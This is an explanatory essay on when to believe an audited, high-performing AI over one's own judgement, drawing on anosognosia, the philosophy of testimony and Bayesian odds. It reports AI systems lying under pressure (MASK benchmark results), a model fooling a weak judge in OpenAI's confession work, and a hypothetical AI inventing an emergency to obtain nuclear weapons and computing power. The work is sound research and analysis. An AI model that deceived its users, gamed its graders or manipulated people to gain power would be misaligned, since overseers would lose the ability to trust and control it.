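# When Should an Audited, High-Performing AI Be Believed Over Your Own Judgement?

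## What does the thought experiment ask?

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, posed a thought experiment about an AI that contradicts its builder. The builder has inspected its code and found no fault, and its past answers have been extremely reliable. One day it makes a claim that sounds insane, and adds that human brains have a built-in tendency to deny it. Yudkowsky asked readers for the craziest such claim they would still be willing to believe.

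The case belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. People learn most of what they know from others, and sensible people often give up an opinion when a better-informed source contradicts it. For example, a patient who feels well accepts a blood test that shows an illness. In such cases people use their own judgement to decide which source to trust. Yudkowsky's AI casts doubt on that judgement too, because it also tells the listener that their mind is faulty on exactly this point.

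### Patients who deny their paralysis

The idea comes from neurology. Each half of the brain controls the opposite side of the body, so a stroke in the right half can paralyse the left arm and leg. Some patients then insist that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky cites a woman who could not move her left arm after such a stroke. When her doctor asked her to move it and she saw that it didn't move, she said it was her daughter's arm. She explained the wedding ring on that hand by saying that her daughter, who had been in the bed with her all week, had borrowed it. When the doctor asked where her own arm was, she looked for it over her left shoulder.

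Neurologists call the condition anosognosia, from Greek words for not knowing one's disease. Most patients give less elaborate answers than this woman did. They say that the arm is tired or stiff, that they don't feel like moving it just now, or that they have just moved it. Estimates of how common the denial is range from a small minority of patients with a paralysed left side to a clear majority. Much of this variation comes from how and when patients are examined. Some examiners count anyone who fails to mention the weakness, while others count only those who deny it when asked directly. Many patients also recover their awareness within days or weeks, so early examinations find more cases. Clinicians report the condition less often after strokes in the left half of the brain, but those strokes often damage speech, which makes it hard for patients to express a denial.

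Putting cold water in the left ear can briefly stop the denial. The water stimulates the organ of balance and, through it, the damaged side of the brain. In one well-known case, a woman admitted during the treatment that her arm had been paralysed for days. Hours later she denied both the paralysis and having admitted it. Some part of her brain had evidently stored the information that her arm was paralysed, but she had not been using it.

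Researchers have not settled on a cause. Cold water's effect is hard to explain on the older view that the denial is a psychological defence against terrible news. A more recent account is based on how the brain controls movement. When a person decides to raise an arm, the brain predicts how the movement will feel and compares the prediction with the signals that come back. If damage stops the comparison, the patient has the intention and the prediction but no error signal, and so feels that the arm has moved. This does not explain why looking at the arm fails to correct the patient, so many researchers propose a second failure, in whatever normally makes people drop a belief when the evidence contradicts it.

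Yudkowsky drew a more dramatic lesson. He found it disturbing that the brain should contain an "absolute denial macro" so simple that one injury could both paralyse an arm and trigger it. In programming, a macro is a short command that runs a longer stored routine. He also mentioned patients who, after brain damage, insist that exact duplicates have replaced their friends. Then he asked whether all humans might share some such damage. If so, everyone would miss an obvious fact and give a ridiculous excuse whenever it came up, and there would be no unaffected doctor to challenge them. This report calls such a defect a *shared blind spot*, meaning a defect common to all humans that hides both some fact and itself.

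The clinical evidence supports less than he concluded from it. Many people with a paralysed arm know that it is paralysed, so paralysis alone does not cause the denial. If current accounts are right, the denial usually requires more than one failure at once. Anosognosia does show that a person can hold a false belief about something in plain view, defend it fluently, and still reason tolerably well about other matters. Some patients deny one disability while complaining of another that the same stroke caused.

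### An AI that you built and inspected

Yudkowsky next asks the reader to imagine having built an AI, and he stipulates a good deal about it:

- You wrote the source code yourself. So far as you can tell from inspecting the AI's thought processes, no damage at a single point could give it anything like anosognosia.
- It has redundant systems with different architectures. If one of them makes a mistake, two others will catch it.
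- It has no capacity for deliberate rationalisation, that is, for inventing reasons to protect a conclusion it already holds.
- Inspection seems to show that it has no intention of deceiving you and has the explicit goal of telling you the truth.
- It has claimed 99% certainty on a couple of hundred occasions, and you know of exactly two on which it was wrong.

An *audit* is an examination of a system's code, internal workings, training or behaviour for faults or hidden aims. A source's *track record* is the set of its past claims that somebody has scored against the truth. A *credence* is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is as likely as not. A source has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches how often it turns out to be right. Of 200 claims made at 99%, a well-calibrated source should get about 198 right,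 as this AI has done. Yudkowsky has good reason to call this performance inhuman, because in experiments people who say they are 99% sure of an answer are wrong far more than 1% of the time.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster informative. A forecaster who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict the tosses. The AI is impressive because it says it is nearly certain and is right about as often as that implies.

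Yudkowsky states outright that the redundant systems exist and that the AI cannot rationalise, but he hedges other claims. The AI has no denial mechanism "so far as you can tell", the inspection "seems to show" honesty, and the two errors are the ones "that you know of". Readers who focus on the firm statements will take the AI's soundness as given, while those who focus on the hedges are in the position of a real engineer who has looked hard, found nothing wrong, and may have misjudged what was there. Yudkowsky himself leaned towards the firmer reading. When someone suggested that the machine might be a glorified chatbot, he answered that the set-up rules this out, since you have seen both the code and the performance. But he still concluded only that you now *arguably* have far better reason to trust what the AI says than to trust your own thoughts.

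The AI then reports that it is 99.9% sure of something it has seen with its own cameras and confirmed from a hundred other sources, and that it thinks the human brain will deny it. That confidence is higher than the 99% in its track record, so even its past successes are not quite the same kind of case.

The report also contains two claims with different support. The cameras and the hundred sources are evidence for the fact itself. The AI only thinks that human brains hide this fact, and no photograph of the fact could establish that. The claim about brains matters a great deal to the listener. If a geologist tells you that there is no hill behind your house, the hill you see from the window counts heavily against the geologist. Unlike the geologist, the AI has explained in advance why its claim looks false to you, but a broken machine could give the same explanation.

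### What the AI might say

Yudkowsky left the AI's report blank and later offered some examples, reminding readers that they had audited the code and watched the AI perform well in many domains. One example, that tin-foil hats really do block mind-control lasers in orbit, is close to a joke, but others deserve more thought.

The AI might say that all mathematical reasoning about infinities contains self-evident contradictions that human mathematicians cannot see. A partly similar case occurred in 1902, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege to point out a contradiction in the system on which Frege had founded arithmetic. The contradiction takes a few lines to state, and Frege had missed it for years, but he recognised it as soon as he read the letter. In Yudkowsky's version, the mathematicians would still not see the contradictions after being told about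 them.

In another example, the AI tells you that you are not above average but in the bottom third. It says most people believe in a huge, fictional underclass so that they can place themselves at the top, and that this is why so many of your friends seem to have doctorates when supposedly only 0.5% of the population does. A more ordinary explanation is that educated people mostly meet other educated people. Still, this claim is closer than the others to something psychologists have found. People tend to rate themselves above average on many desirable traits, and they also tend to think they are less prone to such biases than others are. This common defect partly conceals itself, but it distorts people's estimates rather than making them believe in people who don't exist.

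Another of Yudkowsky's examples is the claim that dogs, cats, cows and many other mammals can reason in language and have often tried to talk to us, while humans can recognise thought only in other humans. Elsewhere he said that he would believe the AI if it told him that all humans have tails, or that sleeping humans get up and run a whole civilisation that their waking selves forget. He would not believe it if it said that 2 + 2 = 3. So even Yudkowsky, who devised the case and was ready to give up the evidence of his eyes, held some beliefs that the AI could not change, though he gave no rule for which ones. He would let the AI overrule him on the mathematics of infinity but not on simple arithmetic, although both are matters of proof. The difference seems to be how directly a person can see that the answer is right.

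### How far the analogy holds

The strange reports differ greatly in how much would have to stay hidden for them to be true. A tail has weight, takes up room in a chair, bleeds when cut and shows on an X-ray. If humans had tails without knowing it, they would have to overlook them in every tailor's measurement, operation and anatomy lesson. Yet doctors readily notice the small tails that a few babies are born with. A blind spot that covered all of these observations would be much broader than the stroke patient's local defect. It would extend through medicine, tailoring and furniture, and would undermine most of what anyone believes about bodies.

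One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that space has four dimensions and human vision drops one of them, which raises a similar difficulty. In four dimensions, a knot in a closed loop of string always comes undone, because the string has an extra direction to slip past itself. People seem to tie knots that hold, so they would have to be hallucinating that too. Claims about infinity or about one's rank among other people have fewer such consequences, so a smaller defect could hide them.

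Another objection is that anosognosia results from sudden change, which would make it a poor model for a defect that everyone has always had. On this view, the parts of a developing brain learn how far to rely on one another. If a region has supplied good information for fifty years, the rest of the brain no longer checks it, and so accepts its output even when a stroke makes it produce nonsense. If the region had been faulty from birth, the brain would have learned not to rely on it and to work around it.

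The objection is plausible, but nobody in the original exchange had evidence for it, and the human eye is a counterexample. Each eye has, from birth, a patch with no light receptors where the optic nerve leaves the retina. The brain fills in the missing part of the scene, and people did not know about the gap until the seventeenth century. A constant, harmless fault can evidently go unnoticed for a lifetime. Natural selection does not act against a harmless blindness, and it has likewise left humans unable to see the ultraviolet patterns on many flowers. It might even preserve a useful false belief, such as an inflated view of oneself that makes one more convincing to others. It would be unlikely to preserve an inability to notice one's own tail or a crowd of living people, because creatures that kept colliding with things they could not perceive would do badly.

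The eye's blind spot also counts against Yudkowsky. Anyone can find it in a minute with two dots on a sheet of paper, and nobody who does refuses to accept the result. People also readily came to believe in ultraviolet light after learning about it from instruments. These universal human failings lack the active, inventive refusal that makes anosognosia so odd. Self-flattery comes closest, but even then people can accept that humans in general flatter themselves while making an exception for themselves.

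A defect shared by all humans would have to be present even in people with strokes, tumours and rare mutations, and one would expect a few of them to lack it. Several of Yudkowsky's readers replied that such people do exist and report what they see, but everyone else calls them mad. That is possible, but it means that the idea of a shared blind spot excludes very little, since it fits both the presence and the absence of dissenters.

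So the analogy supports only the modest conclusion that individual brains can fail in the way Yudkowsky describes, and that all humans have some hidden defects. The defect his AI reports would be the first known one that affects everyone, hides something obvious, and persists even after people are told about it.

### What you would believe and what you should

The stroke patient hears the doctor, understands the words and explains them away. If the AI's listeners had the same condition in full, they would do the same to the AI's claim and wouldn't believe it. Some of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a more extreme defect, in which the AI's message would appear as a string of random letters or a blank line in a list. The thought experiment is useful only if the defect is weaker than the patient's, so that you can understand the claim, find it absurd, and still ask whether you might be the patient.

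It is unclear whether a patient could reason their way out of anosognosia. Yudkowsky wrote that he was very curious whether he could, but that he would not dare to try, even with a drug whose effects were supposedly temporary. One reader replied that the idea made little sense, because if the injury removes the part of the mind that checks beliefs, the patient can no longer do the careful reasoning needed to overcome it.

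All this concerns what people *would* believe, which is a psychological question that experiments can answer. What people *should* believe depends on what their evidence supports, and surveying their reactions won't settle that. The woman with the stroke should have believed her doctor but did not. Someone impressed by a fluent machine may believe it on a subject where it knows no more than they do. Yudkowsky mixes these questions when he asks what you would be *willing* to believe, just after remarking that you arguably have better *reason* to trust the AI. Readers who look for the limit of what they would be willing to believe will find one, but that limit may reflect either good sense or the very defect the AI is describing.

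Pilots face a milder form of this conflict when they fly in cloud. With no horizon in view, even a healthy pilot can feel that the aircraft is flying level while it is turning. Pilots should then believe the instruments, and flying schools drill students to do so because untrained people often would not. But pilots have an advantage over the AI's listener, because physiologists can explain why the inner ear goes wrong in a long, steady turn, and pilots learn this on the ground from people who had no part in making the instruments.

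The pilot is practising *deference*, which means adopting a source's judgement because it is that source's judgement. Deference differs from being persuaded. If the AI gives you an argument and you see that it is sound, the reasons in the argument change your mind, and they would have done so whoever had presented them. In Yudkowsky's case, the AI may be unable to persuade you, because if it is right about your brain, its best reasons will still look worthless to you. You would have to accept the conclusion because of who reached it.

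You would not have to accept the AI's claim all at once. Someone who gives human tails one chance in a trillion might, after hearing the AI, give them one in a thousand. That person still doesn't believe in tails, but their estimate has risen a billionfold, and they might now think it worth taking a fresh look at an X-ray.

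## Is an AI's report testimony or an instrument reading?

*Testimony* is a report that a speaker offers as true and that may lead a hearer to believe it. Someone who relies on it needs the speaker to be both competent (able to get the matter right) and sincere (disposed to say what he believes). A patient who tells a nurse he took his tablets may have misremembered, or he may be lying. An instrument such as a thermometer only has to be accurate. People do rig instruments, but a butcher who sets his scales to read 50 grams too heavy is the one being dishonest.

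Error and insincerity call for different checks. A faulty thermometer goes wrong in the same way whether or not anyone checks it against another, but a liar can tell the truth about everything the hearer can check and lie only about something the hearer can't.

Suppose an AI works out the right answer to 99% of yes-or-no questions, but on a random tenth of them it states the opposite of its answer. Its statements will be true 89.2% of the time. In 89.1% of cases it is right and says so, and in 0.1% it is mistaken and its lie happens to be correct. If it worked out every answer correctly but lied just as often, the total would rise only to 90%. Lies are rarely random, so the hearer may do much worse on the questions where somebody has a reason to deceive.

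Yudkowsky's set-up covers both requirements. The redundant systems and good calibration concern the AI's competence, while the goal of telling the truth and the lack of any intention to deceive concern its sincerity. A source can be sincere without being competent, like the stroke patient, who sincerely believes that the arm is her daughter's but is completely unreliable on the subject. An AI might instead know exactly what human bodies are like but say whatever served some aim of its own. Yudkowsky hedged on the AI's honesty, among other points, so his listener has reason to worry about sincerity too.

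### What entitles a hearer to believe

Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about why anyone should believe a speaker. David Hume held that people rightly believe reports because experience has taught them that such reports usually match the facts. On this view, now called reductionism, trust in testimony must rest on what the hearer has learned in other ways. Elizabeth Fricker, a present-day reductionist, expects hearers to watch for signs of insincerity or incompetence, but not to keep a tally of every speaker's past reports.

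Reductionism carries over to AI with little change. Yudkowsky's builder has the long record of accurate reports that Hume would ask for, and has also inspected the source. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, describes Ernest Sosa's similar view of instruments, that people need some rational basis for accepting what an instrument shows and build one up by using it and finding it accurate. So a reductionist need not decide whether an AI's report is testimony or an instrument reading, as long as there is evidence that the AI is sincere as well as accurate.

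Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, thought this requirement was too strict. Children believe what adults tell them long before they could gather evidence that adults are reliable. Reid held that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe one another, so a hearer may accept a report unless there is a reason not to. C. A. J. Coady revived this position in 1992. He argued that nobody could carry out Hume's check from scratch, because anyone comparing reports with facts already depends on other people for most of those facts and for the meanings of the words.

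Reid's reason for trusting people doesn't extend to machines. An AI gets its tendencies from training, and training that rewards answers people like can teach it to flatter them. Even if the default of trusting testimony did extend to AI, it wouldn't help Yudkowsky's listener much, because it lapses when there is reason for doubt, and being told that all humans have tails is plenty of reason.

Richard Moran objects to treating a speaker's word as just another piece of evidence, like a footprint. When a friend tells you that the shop is open, she takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and you can blame her if it isn't open. Philosophers call this an assurance view. It is hard to see how an AI could give an assurance. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) quotes Sanford Goldberg's observation that when a computer gives out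 false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, never the computer. In Yudkowsky's case you are the programmer. If anyone vouches for what the AI says, it is you, and your guarantee gives you little reason to believe it when the AI has just told you that your judgement is defective.

Jennifer Lackey argues that whether people can learn from a statement depends on whether the statement is reliable, not on whether the speaker believes it. In her best-known example, a schoolteacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because she thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. Her pupils gain knowledge from her even though she doesn't believe what she tells them. On this view, people could also learn from an AI even if it has no beliefs. Insincerity matters when it makes statements less likely to be true, as an ordinary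 liar's aims do. The teacher's disbelief does no harm because her sense of duty keeps the lessons accurate.

### Whether an AI can testify

Most philosophers who write about testimony deny that a machine can give it. Freiman finds three grounds for the denial: a machine has no intention to inform anyone, nobody can assess it as a rational and responsible agent, and nobody can properly trust it, because it can disappoint people but can't betray them. Lackey also restricts testimony to persons, though she uses "person" broadly enough to include some animals. Without that restriction, one branch of her definition might include machines, because it counts an act of communication as testimony if a hearer can reasonably take it to convey the information, whatever the speaker intended.

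Denying that an AI's report is testimony has little effect on how much one should believe it. Fricker calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", since nobody is there making a statement. But as Freiman points out, she also holds that travellers who learn that a machine is speaking have as good a basis for believing it as before, although they no longer have anyone to hold responsible if the train doesn't come.

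Some philosophers have coined new terms for what talking machines produce and what people learn from them. Freiman and Boaz Miller, building on work by Philip Nickel and Billy Wheeler, called the machines' output "quasi-testimony". In a 2023 paper, Freiman called the beliefs people acquire from conversational AI "technology-based beliefs". He thinks accounts of instruments miss something because they were made for devices such as fuel gauges. The petrol in the tank moves the needle, and the driver only has to see the needle and know what it indicates. An AI produces sentences, whose content people can examine and dispute.

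Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new terms answer the questions people have, such as when to rely on an AI. He accepts that present systems probably lack the mental states that testimony requires, but recommends reasoning about them as if they were human testifiers while keeping track of the differences. This advice is more useful to Yudkowsky's listener, because anyone who thinks of the AI as a witness will ask about its motives as well as its competence.

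A related dispute concerns *epistemic authorities*, sources much better placed than you to find the truth in some domain. On some definitions, an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. Rico Hauswald, in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), proposes an account on which AI systems can qualify. Bell explains that Hauswald starts from cases in which people already defer to sources that have no beliefs or don't testify. To Lange, in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), it seems clear that some AI systems already serve as authorities, so he rejects the definitions that require beliefs. By contrast, *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that accurate prediction gives an AI genuine expertise or that people are obliged to rely on it. The dispute affects how much to believe an AI, because some philosophers hold that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons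 altogether.

Even if an AI has no beliefs or intentions and therefore cannot lie, it can give wrong answers for reasons other than error, unlike a thermometer. It may answer a plain question correctly and then give the opposite answer when its instructions make the truth unwelcome. The second answer misleads whoever receives it, whether or not it counts as a lie, and giving the system more knowledge won't prevent this. For practical purposes, an AI is sincere if what it asserts matches what it otherwise treats as true.

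### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Researchers can test for sincerity in this sense. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argued that many tests of honesty really measured knowledge, so a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) could seem more honest just by getting more facts right. They wrote 1,500 examples, each about a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

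Each example gives the model an incentive to say something false. Separately, the researchers ask it about the same matter several times in neutral terms. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares them. The model has lied if its claim under pressure contradicts its belief. A separate accuracy score compares the belief with the truth. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 4%, and repeats that figure under pressure, is therefore honest but inaccurate.

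Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or earlier. In their published ranking, xAI's Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of cases, compared with 44.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No model in the ranking was plainly honest more than 46% of the time, because models often dodged the question or had no settled belief.

The researchers also compared 27 models by the computing power used to train them. Accuracy rose strongly with computing power, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). Honesty tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.60. In a shorter post, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers said they were confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse. Telling a model to be honest and adjusting its internal activity towards the patterns that accompany honest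 answers both helped somewhat. In two older models, each method raised the honesty score by 6% to 14%, but the models still lied a good deal.

Newer models do far better. The top score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, is 96.28%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.33% when it reasons before answering. But the score is the share of replies that aren't lies, so it includes evasions and replies where the model has no clear belief. Scale Labs puts those at roughly 25% to 35% of replies. If that range holds for the leading model, it tells the truth in about 61% to 71% of its replies.

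These figures don't measure how likely an AI is to lie to its builder about a strange fact, because the examples are meant to provoke lies. In many of them, the model deceives somebody else on its user's behalf, and about one in eight examples on the leaderboard asks for disinformation. Yudkowsky's listener puts no such pressure on the AI. But the test treats a model's unpressured answers as its beliefs, so a model that told the same lie in every setting would pass as honest. Catching that model would take an audit for hidden aims.

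### Training a model to admit faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train for sincerity directly. After its main answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking produces a second text, the confession, which lists the instructions the model should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, another model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the reward for the main answer, so admitting to cheating does not reduce that reward.

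In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but did not get the lengths right, then confessed that it had not met the requirement. In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. The main answers got worse while appearing to improve, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. According to OpenAI, this happened because a truthful account backed by evidence is generally easier to produce than a coherent false one.

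Across tests that tempted the model to misbehave, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of its misbehaviour that it failed to confess must be higher, since it did not misbehave every time. If it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it failed to confess 22% of the time when it did. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that most of the missed confessions came from confusion, often because the model had not realised it had gone wrong. Honesty training cannot remove that problem. An AI with an undetected fault in its cameras could sincerely report that humans have tails, and it would not confess to an error because it would not know it had made one.

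### Building a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind current AI, wants to design AI so that the problem of sincerity doesn't arise. He described his plan in an interview with Rob Wiblin in April 2026. He thinks today's models acquire unintended goals because companies train them to imitate people and then to please them. His proposed "Scientist AI" would instead learn to estimate the probability that a given statement is true. It would have no goals of its own and, like a weather model, no stake in the answer.

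If this worked, it would turn the speaker back into an instrument, and its users would only have to worry about error. Bengio suggests using it first to check the actions of other AI systems, by estimating how likely each action is to cause harm. He also thinks it could become a capable agent if someone repeatedly asked it which action would probably achieve a goal safely. When he spoke to Wiblin, he had not yet published the mathematics behind his safety claims. His organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million, and a full-scale model would cost billions. Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice, and some expect the system to come too late to matter.

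Yudkowsky's builder instead gave the AI an explicit goal of telling the truth, and the AI volunteers its strange report. Bengio's basic predictor would only answer questions, so somebody would have to ask it how likely it is that humans have tails. People with a shared blind spot about tails would have little reason to ask.

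## How far should a surprising report move your belief?

Someone who raises their credence in human tails from one in a trillion to one in a thousand after hearing the AI has changed their mind a great deal. Bayes' rule gives the right size for such a change. The rule is simplest when stated in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 is the same as odds of 1 to 4.

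Odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Your *prior* is your credence in the claim before you hear the report, expressed here as odds. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose you think the odds of rain are 1 to 4, and then a friend comes in and says it is raining. If she would say so nine times in ten when it was raining and once in a hundred when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 90. Multiplying your prior odds by 90 gives 90 to 4, or a credence of about 96%.

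The listener who went from one in a trillion to one in a thousand used a likelihood ratio of about a billion. Assuming the AI would certainly report tails if humans had them, the listener must think it would report them falsely only about once in a billion times.

People often forget the prior probability, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Peter Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, gives the example of a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. Suppose a test for it is right 99.9% of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. Out of a billion people, 1,000 have the condition, and 999 of them test positive. About a million healthy people also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a one in a thousand chance of having the condition, although most people would expect it to be nearly certain.

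### Hume's maxim and the broken machine

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume applied similar reasoning to reports of miracles. He argued that testimony can't establish a miracle unless the falsehood of the testimony would be more miraculous than the miracle itself. If a man told him he had seen someone rise from the dead, Hume would ask whether it was more likely that this had happened or that the man was lying or mistaken, and would "always reject the greater miracle", meaning the less likely of the two.

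One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly argued that you can't accept a claim from the AI if it is less plausible than the AI being broken. The reader reasoned that a fault is never very implausible, because people are bad at writing software and overrate how well they have done it, and concluded that AIs can't surprise us very badly.

Another reader thought that a run of correct answers would soon make a fault unlikely, because most bugs appear at once and few could change an important answer without also spoiling the early tests. This reader admitted that such tests would be much less useful against a hostile AI pretending to be friendly. Someone else pointed out that a program with no bugs can still fail by doing exactly what the programmer intended, if the programmer had the wrong idea of how an AI ought to think. The reader who had trusted in testing agreed much later.

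These replies only concern how likely the AI is to be faulty. The other half of the argument, that you should compare this chance directly with the claim's prior probability, can't be right either. If the AI had a one in 1,000 chance of being faulty, you would have to reject every claim with a prior below one in 1,000, yet people sensibly accept much less probable claims from much worse sources every day.

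### Lotteries, dice and coloured balls

Richard Price, who published his friend Bayes's work, objected to Hume in 1767 that people rightly believe even the most ordinary report of a lottery result, though the odds against any particular result are enormous. Price also imagined a newspaper that is right two times out of three and prints nine unusual stories, such as a man living to his hundredth year or a woman giving birth to triplets. A reader who rejected all nine because each was less likely than a newspaper error would be treating the newspaper as if it were never right, when it is right six times in nine.

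Two of Yudkowsky's readers repeated the argument without mentioning Price. One of them treated the AI as a truth detector that is wrong once in 1,000 times, and so proposed to multiply the odds of anything it said by about 1,000. The other asked what he would do if someone rolled a die with a million sides and said they were 99.9% sure that it had landed on 749,763. By his method, he would give that number only one chance in 1,000. If the speaker really is right 99.9% of the time, he should give it 99.9%:

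- Before the report, the odds on 749,763 are 1 to 999,999.
- If the die did land on 749,763, the chance of the report is 0.999.
- If it landed on another number, the speaker must first make a mistake, which has a chance of 0.001, and must then pick this wrong number out of 999,999 wrong numbers. The chance of the report is 0.001 ÷ 999,999, or about one in a billion.
- The likelihood ratio is therefore 999 × 999,999.
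- Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 999 to 1, which is 99.9%.

The low odds of rolling the number cancel out, because a mistaken speaker is just as unlikely to name it. The first reader conceded that he had used the wrong set of possibilities. His figure would be right for a speaker who only answers yes or no about a number chosen in advance. Such a speaker would say yes correctly about once in a million rolls and mistakenly about once in a thousand, so 99.9% of the yeses would be wrong.

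Price also claimed too much when he said that if a witness has no motive to deceive, the improbability of an event never makes the witness's report of it less credible. In one of his examples, a witness who is mistaken one time in ten says that somebody reached in the dark into a heap of 99 white balls and one black ball and took out the black one. Price put the odds that the report was true at 9 to 1.

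John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), uses an analysis by Pierre-Simon Laplace to show where Price went wrong. A witness reports the colour of balls drawn from an urn that holds 99 white balls and one black. In 1,000 draws, the black ball comes out about 10 times, and the witness correctly reports it 9 times. A white ball comes out about 990 times, and the witness mistakenly calls it black 99 times. Only 9 of the 108 reports of a black ball are true, or one in 12. False reports of black are this common because a witness who misjudges a white ball can only call it black, whereas someone who misreads a lottery ticket could report any of many wrong numbers. The witness is still right 90% of the time overall, because most reports are of white balls and almost all of those are correct. An AI with an excellent record could likewise be wrong most of the times it says something astonishing.

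Laplace also considered a lottery witness who has an interest in one of the numbers. Suppose the person rolling the million-sided die has a bet on 749,763, and names that number whenever they don't tell the truth. They are still right 99.9% of the time. But when the die lands on another number, they have one chance in 1,000 of naming 749,763 anyway, while the die lands on 749,763 only once in a million rolls on average. So when they name it, the probability that it came up is only about 0.1%. The same report can therefore deserve 99.9% credence from one speaker and 0.1% from another, even if both are equally reliable overall.

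Earman concludes from the case of the balls that, for any witness who can lie or make a mistake, some story is too improbable to believe on that witness's word alone. He also concludes that a good enough witness could make any story credible, as long as it has some chance of being true. Yudkowsky's question about the craziest believable claim has no single answer, because the limit depends on the AI and on how it would go wrong.

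### What a faulty AI would say

In a simple model, let *m* be the chance that the AI is faulty, in competence or honesty, and let *k* be the chance that a faulty AI would say exactly this. Assume that a sound AI would report the claim if it were true and would never assert it if it were false. The chance of hearing the report if the claim is false is then *m* × *k*, and the likelihood ratio is 1/(*m* × *k*). If a sound AI would report the truth only half the time, the final odds are half as good. An audit that finds nothing wrong is a reason to lower *m*, but you may learn little about *k* from it.

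Suppose *m* and *k* are both one in 1,000. The chance of a false report is then one in a million, and hearing the report multiplies your odds by a million. A claim with a prior of one in a billion ends at odds of 1 to 1,000, so you should still reject it. A claim with a prior of one in 10,000 ends at odds of 100 to 1, so you should believe it. A reader who compared the prior only with the chance of a broken AI would wrongly reject the second claim too, because one in 10,000 is less than one in 1,000.

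The table keeps *m* at one in 1,000 and shows the approximate odds on the claim after the report.

| Prior of the claim | *k* = 1 in 1,000 | *k* = 1 in 10 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| 1 in a million | 1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 |

The report should also change your opinion of the AI. If the AI makes the one-in-a-billion claim when *k* is one in 1,000, the chance that it is faulty rises from 0.1% to about 99.9%. Even if it makes the one-in-10,000 claim and you believe it, that chance rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

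When *k* is 1, a faulty AI is certain to make this claim, and the rule of comparing the claim's probability with the chance of a fault is roughly right. Because *k* depends on the kind of fault, a listener needs to know how AIs go wrong as well as how often. A fault that scrambled the AI's output at random could produce countless different absurd claims, so *k* would be tiny for any one of them. But a systematic fault, such as a camera flaw that put a dark streak behind every person the AI saw, might well lead it to report that humans have tails. Since *k* is an average over all the faults the AI might have, it would be at least one in 50 if one faulty AI in 50 had this flaw and always reported tails because of it.

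A hidden aim can also lead an AI to make a surprising claim. In one reader's example, the AI says that the Bible is literally true, that the Rapture is a few months away, and that almost everyone will go to hell. It says the only hope is to give it all the world's nuclear weapons and computing power so that it can kill God first. An AI that wanted weapons would have a strong reason to invent an emergency that only it could deal with. Another reader replied that they would sooner believe a blind spot had kept them from noticing the AI's hostility than believe its claim.

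It is safer to describe the report broadly, as a claim that you must hand over the weapons to avoid a disaster. An AI that wanted the weapons would be very likely to say something like that. Specifying the particular emergency makes *k* smaller, because the AI could have made up a thousand others, but it also lowers the prior, because each particular emergency is unlikely.

A claim is less suspicious when it brings the AI no obvious benefit, and it is hard to see what an AI would gain from persuading people that they have tails. This lowers *k* but doesn't make it negligible, because a listener may fail to see what a cleverer speaker wants.

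The AI also claims that human brains deny the fact, but this barely changes the likelihood ratio, because a sound AI and a faulty one would probably both say so.

### Three systems and a hundred sources

Yudkowsky's AI has redundant systems with different designs, and it has confirmed its report from a hundred other sources. Charles Babbage argued in 1838 that enough independent witnesses could outweigh the improbability of any miracle, assuming that each told the truth more often than not. Earman shows that each witness only has to be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. Suppose each would report it 90% of the time if it happened and 60% of the time if it didn't. One such witness multiplies the odds that it happened by only 1.5, but 50 independent witnesses multiply them by more than 600 million.

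The witnesses must make their mistakes independently, which is a demanding condition. Suppose that each of the AI's three systems always confirms a true claim and wrongly confirms a false one once in 100 times. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly confirm the same false claim once in a million times. But if they share a camera, and a defect in it makes them all wrong together once in 1,000 times, all three will wrongly confirm a false claim about once in 1,000 times. With that shared fault, confirmation by one system gives a likelihood ratio of 91, by two 909, and by three 999. Adding more systems that use the same camera could never raise the ratio above 1,000.

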